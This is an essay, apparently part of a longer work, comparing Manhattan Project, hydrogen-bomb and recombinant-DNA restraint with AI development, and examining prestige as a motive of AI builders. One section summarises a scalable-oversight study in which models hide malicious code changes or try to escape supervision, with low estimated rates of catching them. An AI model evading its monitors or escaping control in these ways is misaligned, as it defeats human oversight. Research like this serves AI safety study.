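Between 1942 and 1975, some physicists and biologists feared what they were making, as some researchers at AI companies do now. Their responses included checking the danger by calculation, resigning, petitioning, advising their government to hold back, and suspending their own experiments. The calculations and the suspension worked, though partly for reasons that don't apply to AI.

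### Whether a bomb could burn the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the explosion heated the air enough, each burning patch might ignite the next until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, was so worried that he traveled to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

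Another of the physicists, Hans Bethe, described working on the problem in an interview that Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Teller then made a fuller calculation with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, and their report stayed classified until 1973.

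The report, dated 1946, compares the rate at which burning nitrogen gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as fast-moving electrons radiate it away. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where the three physicists didn't know a quantity, they chose values that made ignition more likely, such as assuming that every direct hit between two nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. The physicists nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

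Compton's part in the story became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that he told her it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation gave a figure slightly below that. Bethe replied in the 1970s that she had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Later writers have copied the number inconsistently. Horgan gives one in three million, and a 2025 paper on AI gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times Horgan's figure.

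Bethe was right about nitrogen, but a probability was still useful to Compton, who hadn't seen Bethe's calculation. Even someone who had seen it would have to consider whether it contained a mistake. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got three times as much. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. Ord therefore doubts that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation was below 1%. The comparison seems slightly unfair, because the Bravo team had to predict a yield, while the ignition team only had to show that a fire couldn't spread, and exaggerated the dangers to leave room for error.

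Ord's complaint about who checked the calculation is harder to answer. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the physicists who did the checking wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests a second team could have worked on the problem independently, and a "red team" could have prepared the strongest case for stopping. He also doubts that a handful of scientists from one nation had any right to decide for everyone else.

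The physicists gave up very little by taking the fear seriously. Bethe answered quickly and the project didn't have to slow down, so we don't know what they would have done if he had put the risk at one in a thousand. Compton's reported limit of three in a million is still a useful comparison. With about 2.3 billion people in the world, it meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. A developer who puts *p* at 10% accepts a risk more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. At 1%, the risk is more than 3,000 times the limit.

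### A Compton figure for AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT proposed a similar figure for AI in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control, and tried to show how someone might begin to calculate it.

One common plan for controlling superintelligence is to have a trusted AI supervise a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues tested single steps of this plan with games that pit one model against another. In one game, a model hides a malicious change in a computer program and the other has to find it. In another, a model playing an AI at a fictional company tries to escape and the other tries to stop it. The researchers rated the models the way chess players are rated, and used the results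 to estimate how often a whole chain of supervision would succeed against an AI 400 points stronger than the first supervisor. In chess, a player who is 400 points stronger should score about ten times as many points as their opponent.

Supervision succeeded in an estimated 9.4% of cases in the escape game, 10% in the programming game and 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about spotting a liar. It succeeded 51.7% of the time when the supervisor judged a debate between two models, but guessing at random would succeed half the time.

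Tegmark put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence at 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). That is close to the failure rate in three of the games, but the games alone can't support such a figure. Their designers told the models to deceive, and the models only had to talk about escaping. A developer could also combine several kinds of supervision, or decide not to launch a system that was 400 points too strong. Engels and colleagues accept that their settings are simplified and call the work a first small step.

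The proposal is more useful as a demand on companies. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark wants several companies to agree on a method and publish what they find, because "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". Publishing the calculations would at least reveal which assumptions kept a company's estimate of the risk low. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could use the known behaviour of nuclei and electrons to set a limit on the danger. Nobody has comparable laws for minds, so an estimate that looked as solid as theirs might reassure people far more than it should.

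The figure would also apply to only one attempt, so the total risk would grow with each stronger system. Häggström gave this warning about successive releases.

### Jonas on never gambling with humanity

Compton's preference for slavery over a small chance of extinction resembles a principle the philosopher Hans Jonas defended in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Jonas thought older moral theories had dealt mostly with neighbours and the near future, because people could do little harm beyond them. In his view, modern technology creates new duties because it can damage the whole planet and every later generation, while our ability to predict its effects lags behind.

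Hans Jonas argued that when so much is at stake, the worse forecast should take priority over the better one, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He also argued that no one should ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity. Someone may bet their own savings, but they have no right to bet the future of people who don't exist yet and can't consent. He included "essence" because he thought survival wasn't enough, so he would presumably object to a city whose comfortable residents could never again decide anything important.

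Jonas's principle rules out Bostrom's surgery argument. Lives of 1,400 years would be a great improvement, but humanity can survive without them, so on this view they can't justify risking everyone.

One objection is that the principle sets no minimum probability. Read strictly, it would have forbidden the first atomic test as long as Bethe might have made a mistake, and it would forbid much ordinary science for which somebody can imagine a fatal outcome. Jonas could answer that he meant credible forecasts, and a developer can hardly deny that its own estimate of 10% is credible. But the principle also gives no clear answer when every option endangers humanity. A developer who believes that a careless rival will launch next year can say that the rival winning is the worse forecast. To judge that claim we have to compare probabilities, much as we did with *d*. The principle is therefore a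 strong reply to developers who cite the benefits of AI, but a much weaker one to those who cite their competitors.

### Rotblat leaves and the Chicago scientists petition

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, joined the atomic project out of fear of a competitor. He thought the only way to stop Hitler using an atomic bomb was to be able to retaliate. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he said this argument let him "still [his] conscience" and begin experiments in late 1939. He moved to Los Alamos at the start of 1944.

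That March, Rotblat recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. His reason for working on the project was gone, so he left before Christmas.

When Rotblat left, security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. US authorities nearly stopped him from going and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to the summary of an interview at Digital Commonwealth. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, notes that the story apparently wasn't public until Rotblat told it in 1985, and warns that it is more complicated than the usual account, in which he left out of pure conviction. Rotblat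 later shared a Nobel Peace Prize, but his departure didn't delay the bomb, and for 40 years hardly anyone could learn from his example.

However, he acted as a sincere builder should. He had joined because someone else might build the bomb first, and he stopped when he found that nobody would. According to CERN Courier, few of his colleagues asked whether they should continue, although Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

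Germany stopped trying to develop a bomb in 1942, so the main rival wasn't racing for most of the Manhattan Project. Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt had helped start American research, said afterwards that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. Ord still thinks it was reasonable to race, given what people knew at the time. But ignorance of the enemy's progress made things worse in at least one case, although the race model discussed earlier implies that information about rivals increases the danger. In 1943 some leading scientists feared that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, so they began to work out how to do the same.

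The scientists who stayed tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at Compton's laboratory in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Compton, Oppenheimer and two other scientists advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July, Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, got about 70 colleagues to sign a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the terms of surrender in detail and refused them, and even then to consider the moral responsibility. Army officials held on to the petition, and Truman probably never saw it.

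The petitioners failed partly because they used secret channels that their opponents controlled, and partly because they acted so late. By July the government had the bomb ready and no longer needed the scientists' help to drop it. An AI researcher today has a big advantage over Rotblat and Szilard because she can tell the public why she objects. But if she waits until her company has built a superintelligence, she may have no more influence than they had.

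### Anders on what people can't imagine

The philosopher Günther Anders wondered how decent people could do such work calmly. In *The Outdatedness of Human Beings* (1956), he argued that our ability to make things has outgrown our ability to imagine and feel their effects. He called this the Promethean gap. We can mourn one death and perhaps picture ten, but nobody can feel grief or responsibility in proportion to a hundred thousand.

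Dividing up the work widens the gap. Claude Eatherly flew the weather plane that reported clear skies over Hiroshima, but a different crew dropped the atomic bomb. He later became mentally ill and committed petty crimes. Anders, who began writing to him in 1959, thought his guilt was a sane response to what he had helped to do, though a journalist who investigated Eatherly in the 1960s doubted that guilt explained his behaviour. Anders thought the rest of us have a duty to stretch our imaginations until we can grasp what our machines can do.

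This describes quite well how an engineer can spend the morning speeding up a training run and never connect it with eight billion people. But vivid feeling isn't necessary for responsible action, and it may not be enough either. Bridge designers protect thousands of strangers they never picture by following a safety standard. Compton's limit, if he really had one, would have worked the same way. Carlsmith has thought hard about how his employer might help cause extinction, and he still works there. A failure to imagine the danger isn't what keeps people like him at AI companies, so teaching them to imagine it more vividly may not change what they do.

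### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and Teller and others called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran America's nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers whether to pursue it. Eight of the nine members met that October, with Oppenheimer as chair. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight advised against the effort.

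The members disagreed about whether the refusal should depend on the Soviets. Six wrote that nobody should ever build the weapon, since it could become a tool of genocide, and that America could set an example by holding back. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil "in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought other countries could probably detect a test that broke the pledge, which was reasonable because American aircraft had just picked up debris from the Soviet bomb.

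AI developers are having much the same argument now. The six took a position like Häggström's, that anyone who fears destroying the world should hold back regardless of what others do. Fermi and Rabi wanted something closer to the agreement Amodei says he wants.

Neither version succeeded. Three of the five commissioners opposed the programme, but the military and its supporters in Congress wanted the bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Bethe publicly opposed the bomb that April in an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), but later helped to build it. After Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, Oppenheimer called it "technically sweet" and dropped his objection. His earlier opposition was among the charges at the 1954 hearing that ended his access to secret work.

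The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1955. We can't know whether the pledge would have prevented this. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued that America could safely have waited anyway, because it had many more atomic bombs than its rival and a Soviet test would have alerted it in time to catch up. York's argument is hard to apply to AI, where the leading developer is only months ahead and could lose that lead without any event as visible as a bomb test.

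### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer. Berg didn't think they would, but he couldn't rule it out, so he postponed the experiment.

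In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments with the genes of tumour viruses and experiments that could spread resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments they judged more dangerous. Riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. Lawyers at the meeting had warned the scientists that they could be sued if someone fell ill, which seems to have helped them agree.

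The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research of this kind, made the precautions a condition of its grants in 1976. Over the next few years experiments suggested that the danger was much smaller than Berg had feared, and the NIH relaxed the rules. The pause had delayed some impatient researchers by several months, and a few of them later thought it had been a mistake. I think it was worth the delay, since nobody knew in 1974 how the experiments would turn out. A better criticism is that nearly everyone who decided at Asilomar was a biologist who wanted to resume work. They also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made it easier to agree.

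### How AI compares

The earlier cases differ from AI in ways that affect whether restraint could work.

| | Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Superintelligence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could scientists calculate the risk? | Ignition yes, an arms race no | No | Not at first, but experiments soon helped | No |
| Competing groups | One large programme after 1942 | Two governments | Many laboratories, few funders | Several companies in at least two countries |
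| Commercial pressure | Very little | Very little | Very little | Intense |
| Could outsiders verify a pause? | No | Tests yes, design work no | Partly | Only with access to the companies |

Physicists could answer the ignition question in advance, and biologists could test their fears on mice. In 1979, for example, NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying the genes of a mouse tumour virus were far less likely to infect mice than the virus itself. AI developers can test each model too, but the danger they fear most comes from a system more capable than any they have tested. If such a system goes wrong, they may not get to repeat the experiment. This is a reason to pause for longer than the biologists did, but it also makes it harder to decide when to end a pause.

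There are fewer frontier AI developers today than there were DNA laboratories in 1974, so their number alone doesn't rule out an agreement. But the NIH could punish an American laboratory by withdrawing its grant, and no single funder has that power over AI companies in both the United States and China. In this respect the companies are more like the American and Soviet governments in 1949, each afraid of what the other would do.

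The biggest difference between AI and the DNA pause is money. Genentech, the first company founded to sell products of the new technique, started in 1976, a year after Asilomar. Berg wrote in 2008 that a similar agreement would be much harder to reach in fields where scientists work for companies. The biologists who paused in 1974 mostly risked someone else making a discovery first. An AI company that pauses may also lose customers, investors and staff, and its employees' shares may fall in value.

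A nuclear test could be detected from another continent. Biologists mostly wanted to publish their results, so a laboratory that broke the pause would have had to reveal the breach or keep its work secret. An AI company can profit from a new model without publishing its training methods, or use the model privately to build the next one. Large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders can estimate how much power they use but can't tell from that whether the chips are serving customers or training a more dangerous system. To find out, inspectors would need to see the companies' internal records and computers. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of this checking, if the companies gave them full access and their rivals did the same.

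## How prestige and pride influence the decision to build

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 had little money at stake, but each risked losing credit for a discovery, a risk AI researchers can also face. Prestige is the standing that other people grant for an achievement or position, and pride is a person's own satisfaction in it. Someone can have either without the other, as when an engineer is proud of work that nobody has heard of.

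### Credit for being first

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists fight so bitterly over who discovered something first because recognition is all they keep from a discovery. When they publish it, they give it away for everyone to use, and their colleagues reserve most of the recognition for whoever was first. Vanity couldn't fully explain the fights, because some of the scientists were modest about everything else.

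Charles Darwin wrote out his theory of evolution in 1844 but didn't publish it. In June 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing much the same theory, and within 17 months Darwin had a book in print. Darwin's work didn't suffer from the hurry, but other scientists' work sometimes does. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins, using a shared database that records when each team started and how good its result was. In *Race to the Bottom*, they found that the most promising projects attracted the most rivals, and that biologists finished these projects faster and did them less well. In *Scooped!*, they found that teams who lost a race got about 20% fewer citations as a result, while the biologists they surveyed expected to lose much more. So people may rush partly because they overestimate how much they would lose by coming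 second.

The race model described earlier shows how this could increase the danger from AI. In that model, a team's enmity, *e*, is how much less it values a rival's safe success than its own. A team could have high enmity without hating anyone, just because it wants to be the team people remember. With five teams, a maximum skill of 1 and no information about who is ahead, each team's care settles at 1 / (5 × *e*). The chance of disaster is then 20% if *e* is 0.25, but 60% if the wish to be first raises *e* to 0.5.

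Merton also studied 264 discoveries that two or more scientists made independently. If superintelligence is like these, the first developer would get most of the credit for something that was about to happen anyway, and could earn a great reputation by being a few weeks faster.

### From wanting credit to discounting the danger

*The Economy of Esteem* (2004), by the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit, describes esteem as a scarce good that people compete for, much as they compete for money. How much you get depends on how you compare with others and on who is watching. But you can't buy it directly, because nobody can admire you at will. People who visibly chase esteem also tend to lose it, so anyone who wants it has good reason to hide that.

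Frontier AI companies should attract people who want prestige, because there are few such companies, they get worldwide attention, and many of the best people in the field work there. Suppose that 20 of 100 able researchers care a lot about prestige. If half of them join a frontier developer, but only a tenth of the other 80 do, the prestige-seekers make up 10 of the 18 recruits. The unilateralist's curse also selects for optimism, because when each developer decides independently whether to build, those who most underestimate the risks or overestimate the benefits are the most likely to go ahead.

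Brennan and Pettit point out that members of a group share its standing. A researcher who has spent years at a famous company may come to think of its achievements as hers. If she then admitted that the work endangers everyone, she would have to think less of herself.

A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues shows how easily taking a side affects judgement. Pairs of students negotiated over a real accident case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. They also guessed what the judge would award, and earned a bonus if they came close. When students knew which side they were on before they read the evidence, the two sides' guesses differed by about $18,500 on average. When they learned their side only after reading it, the gap was about $7,000, and far fewer pairs failed to settle. The students had a little money at stake but no reputation, so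 the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pride. Still, several years in a role could affect judgement more than an afternoon did, so a researcher would be wise to write down her *p* before she accepts the job.

The danger of building AI that may disempower humanity makes the work less prestigious to some audiences, but it can also add to the prestige. If a machine might end human history, the people building it are obviously doing something important, and a founder can enjoy that importance while talking sincerely about the risk.

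So pride can push *p* in either direction, because it gives builders a reason to think AI is extremely powerful and a reason to think their own work is safe. They can believe both if they think AI is dangerous in general but much less so in their own hands. Pride is therefore more likely to distort *d* than *p*, where *d* is the difference one developer makes to the total risk. Someone who gives a high *p* isn't necessarily humble if he also thinks humanity needs his company in particular, though he may be right that it does.

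There is good evidence that competition for credit makes scientists hurry. The later steps in the argument are plausible, but they rest on general psychology rather than studies of AI companies, where high pay could produce much of the same behaviour.

### What Oppenheimer and Hinton said about themselves

At his 1954 hearing, Robert Oppenheimer said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". According to Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), he added that people argue about what to do with it only after their technical success, as had happened with the atomic bomb.

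Oppenheimer was testifying about his own decisions, so this is better evidence than most remarks about motive. But he was also defending himself against accusers who wanted to know why he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and then stopped opposing it, and saying that the design was irresistible was a fairly innocent explanation. His explanation also leaves out the fear of Germany that brought many of his colleagues to the project. And what he described was closer to curiosity than to a desire for prestige, since the appeal of a puzzle doesn't depend on anyone learning who solved it.

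There are some signs that Oppenheimer wanted the credit too. A letter in Physics Today's *Of Martians, aerodynamics, and fathering the bomb* says that he often claimed not to want the title "father of the atomic bomb", but was frequently proud of his part in it after Hiroshima. Edward Teller, in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, called a famous line of Oppenheimer's a remarkable example of "the conceit of scientists". But Teller was Oppenheimer's enemy, and the same letter suggests that Teller denied Stanislaw Ulam credit for the hydrogen bomb, so his opinion is weak evidence.

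Geoffrey Hinton used the same idea to explain his own work. At a conference in 2015, he told Nick Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The New Yorker reported the exchange that year, and *Geoff Hinton quits Google* reproduces it. Hinton had stopped paraphrasing Oppenheimer this way by the time he left Google in 2023, according to the New York Times article quoted in ayjay's *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*. He told the Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

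Hinton had little to gain from either admission, so they are strong evidence that curiosity influenced him, but they provide almost no evidence about prestige. He comes closest to discussing it in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, where he recalls a lot of pressure to succeed academically as a child in a family of famous researchers. This is weak evidence that prestige influenced his work, because many people grow up under that pressure without building anything dangerous.

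In 2025 Hinton told an interviewer that he didn't feel very guilty because without him things "might have been delayed a week or two", according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. That others would have acted is a poor excuse, for the reasons Glover and Parfit gave. The same reasoning would also reduce the credit a builder deserves, since someone whose absence would have delayed the work by only two weeks could be credited with only two weeks of progress.

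### Taking credit for the sin

In 1947 Oppenheimer told an audience that physicists had "known sin", and Time's *Expiation* reported his view that those who had worked on atomic weapons felt a troubled sense of responsibility. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had also worked on the bomb, supposedly responded that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

Quotewise's *Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin* attributes the line to von Neumann without giving a source. The line seems to come from the memoirs of his friend Ulam, which appeared almost 20 years after von Neumann died. Even if von Neumann said it, he was guessing about someone else's motives.

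The suggestion that people confess guilt to claim credit is a clever guess, because a confession does imply that the speaker's work mattered. But people who sincerely feel guilty say the same things, so we have to look at what else they do. People who wanted credit for a sin would exaggerate their part in it. Hinton instead says that his absence would have made a difference of a week or two. He also gave up his position at Google to speak freely.

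### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The following year Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. He thought it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

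By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would run a new for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent Elon Musk and Sam Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that although he said he didn't want to control the final AI, he had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. They also questioned Altman's desire to be chief executive, asking him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work.) In the version in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they also admit that they hadn't been fully truthful in the negotiation either. Musk replied the same day that he'd had enough.

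Many of these emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. Each side had a reason to pick emails that embarrassed the other, but the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, when they had less reason to write with the public in mind. The emails are good evidence that the founders started OpenAI partly because they feared Google, and that they soon distrusted one another's motives.

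The documents from the Musk v. Altman case are much weaker evidence about prestige. Sutskever and Brockman suspected Altman of something, but their question doesn't establish what he wanted. Musk's wish for control isn't necessarily vanity either, since someone who thinks everyone else is careless would also want to be in charge. According to an adviser's summary in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, Sutskever and Brockman wanted an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. That could have been a matter of principle, or they might have wanted more power for themselves.

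### Money, fear and good intentions

Other motives could explain most of this behaviour. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics programme, lists riches, the glory of invention and the satisfaction of solving hard puzzles as reasons people keep building AI despite the danger. It also lists optimism, sunk costs and the fear of missing out, which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni thinks is the strongest. The list is sensible, but nobody has measured how much each motive contributes.

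Money matters at companies that pay some engineers half a million dollars a year. It explains less about founders who already have more than they could spend and still work long hours. They might want prestige, enjoy the work, or think it a duty. Fear of rivals is the best documented motive, but it can be hard to distinguish from a desire for prestige because both make a person want to win. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the intense rivalry between the two companies, and that could be true whatever caused the rivalry.

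Builders most often say that they are motivated by altruism. When Altman called for limits on superintelligence in November 2026, he wrote that he loves technology and technological acceleration, "but I love people more", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This may be true, but if Brennan and Pettit are right that people who want esteem have to hide that desire, a prestige-seeker would say much the same. The most direct evidence that prestige motivates builders is therefore the occasional admission. The Anthropic employee who said that his status affected his thinking much more than his shares did is one example, though his account can't show what motivates thousands of others.

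### When pride is deserved

Wanting a great reputation isn't always a fault. Aristotle thought honour was the greatest of the external goods, and he praised people with "greatness of soul", who think themselves worthy of great things and are right. He called people vain if they claimed more than they deserved and small-souled if they claimed less, and he considered smallness of soul the more common and the worse fault. On this view, a brilliant researcher needn't pretend to be ordinary.

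But Aristotle also thought that nobody could be great-souled without being good. A builder who goes ahead at a *p* of 10% claims to be fit to decide, on behalf of eight billion people, that they should run the risk. A talent for training models doesn't make anyone worthy of that, so by Aristotle's standard the claim is vanity even if the talent is real. Aristotle's great-souled person is willing to risk his own life in great dangers, which is different from risking other people's.

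"Hubris" now means overconfidence that ends in ruin, which is presumably what Jacob Coxon meant when he called the race a hubristic gamble. In classical Athens, the word was mainly about how you treat others. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* defines hubris as shaming someone purely for pleasure, and says that people do it because it makes them feel superior. Athenians could prosecute one another for it. AI developers don't set out to humiliate anybody, so the charge doesn't strictly fit. But a developer who never considers whether the farmer in Bangladesh would agree to the risk treats her as though she didn't count, and that would be wrong even if his confidence in his machine turned out to be justified.

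Adam Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people want to be praiseworthy as well as praised, which means deserving praise whether or not they get it. He considered it vain to enjoy applause for things one didn't do, and thought a person who loves praiseworthiness would do the right thing even if nobody ever found out.

Adam Smith thought scientists were unusually indifferent to public opinion. He had heard that the public neglected Isaac Newton's *Principia* for several years, and doubted that this disturbed Newton for even a quarter of an hour. But when Newton and Leibniz disputed who had invented calculus, the Royal Society appointed a supposedly impartial committee, and Newton, who was the Society's president, secretly wrote most of the committee's report.

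Smith's distinction often applies at AI companies. An engineer might find a flaw that would take three months to fix, in a model that would probably be fine without the repair. If she fixes it, no disaster follows, no one thanks her, and a rival gets the headlines. Someone who only wants praise has little reason to make the repair.

### Whether a vain motive makes the act wrong

T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) argues that motives usually don't affect whether an act is permissible. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a weapons factory when doing so will kill some civilians nearby. We would tell him to consider how important the factory is and how many people would be killed. It would be odd to tell him to examine his feelings and go ahead only if he finds no hatred there. Judith Jarvis Thomson had made a similar argument. For Scanlon, the reasons people act on mostly affect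 the meaning of what they do, and so how others should regard them. A pilot who enjoys bombing a legitimate target acts permissibly, but his comrades may well want nothing more to do with him.

In *Motive and Rightness* (2011), the philosopher Steven Sverdlik defends the opposing view that a motive can sometimes make an act wrong. Discrimination is probably the best example. A landlord may choose between two good tenants more or less as he likes, but he wrongs an applicant if he turns her away because of her race. Scanlon can reply that racist refusals are wrong because of what they mean to people who face them repeatedly. But that meaning comes from the landlord's reason, so his reason does seem to affect whether he may turn her away.

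Building AI is more like the bombing than the tenancy. Suppose Clara's company lowers the total risk from 12% to 10%, and she runs it because she wants a statue. The farmer is safer because of Clara, so it would be strange for the farmer to demand that Clara stop until her motives improve. The farmer might still reasonably despise her. Clara's vanity doesn't make it wrong for her to build AI in this case, though it takes away most of the moral credit. A risky project that offers only glory is wrong, but that is because nobody else gains from it.

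Motives can still affect permissibility indirectly, as Scanlon accepts, by changing what a person is likely to do next. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Clara will one day get evidence that she ought to stop. If her pride would make her carry on in half of those cases, and carrying on would add 20 percentage points of risk, her pride adds 3 points on average. Her company then raises the risk by 1 point, or 80 million expected deaths, instead of lowering it by 2. People who fund or regulate her therefore have good reason to care why she is building.

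### Whether the developer would step aside

Builders' descriptions of their own motives are unreliable, so a better test is to ask what they would do if a safer rival could finish building the AI instead. Suppose a developer's own system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the rival's has a 1% chance. Stepping aside would save 720 million lives in expectation. But in the race model, a fairly mild preference for winning is enough to make the developer carry on. If it values the rival's success 10% less than its own, carrying on is worth 0.90 to it and stepping aside is worth 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89.

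Refusing to step aside doesn't prove vanity, because the developer may doubt that the rival is safer, or fear what it would do with so much power. Suppose outside evaluators have settled both points. We can then vary the offer to separate the remaining motives:

| Developer's main motive | Step aside for shares in the rival, with no role | Step aside for an unnamed, modestly paid research job at the rival |
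|---|---|---|
| Money | Accept | Refuse |
| Curiosity | Refuse | Accept |
| Prestige | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fear of careless rivals | Accept | Accept |
| Concern for others | Accept | Accept |

Real people have several of these motives at once, and few will ever get such an offer. But anyone can consider which offers they would take, and they would learn something about their motives if they were reluctant to accept either.

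In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This was an admirable promise for an ambitious young organisation, though it left OpenAI to judge whether any rival was safe enough to help.

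OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the promise still stands. Its website still carried the charter in June 2026, but in *Our principles*, published that April, Altman (2026) wrote only that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on safety before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. That is a reasonable guess about its intentions, but leaving a promise out of a new document doesn't cancel it. Altman also promised in the same document to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, so he ought to say whether this promise has changed.

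The promise may also lapse without anyone breaking it, because it applies only if another project is about to reach AGI before OpenAI does. In September 2026 Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "for me personally, I do think we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. If he is right, no rival can reach AGI first. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI hadn't shown that its new model meets the charter's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work.

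OpenAI's recent conduct gives little sign that it would yield to a competitor. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* says Altman reportedly told staff in the autumn that the company must not lose ground. OpenAI could defend refusing to yield on grounds other than pride, since Altman's principles warn against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and helping one rival win might bring that about. Before yielding, OpenAI would also need to know whose systems were safer. An agreement with Anthropic to test each other's commercial models would help a little, and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the two companies were negotiating one in September.

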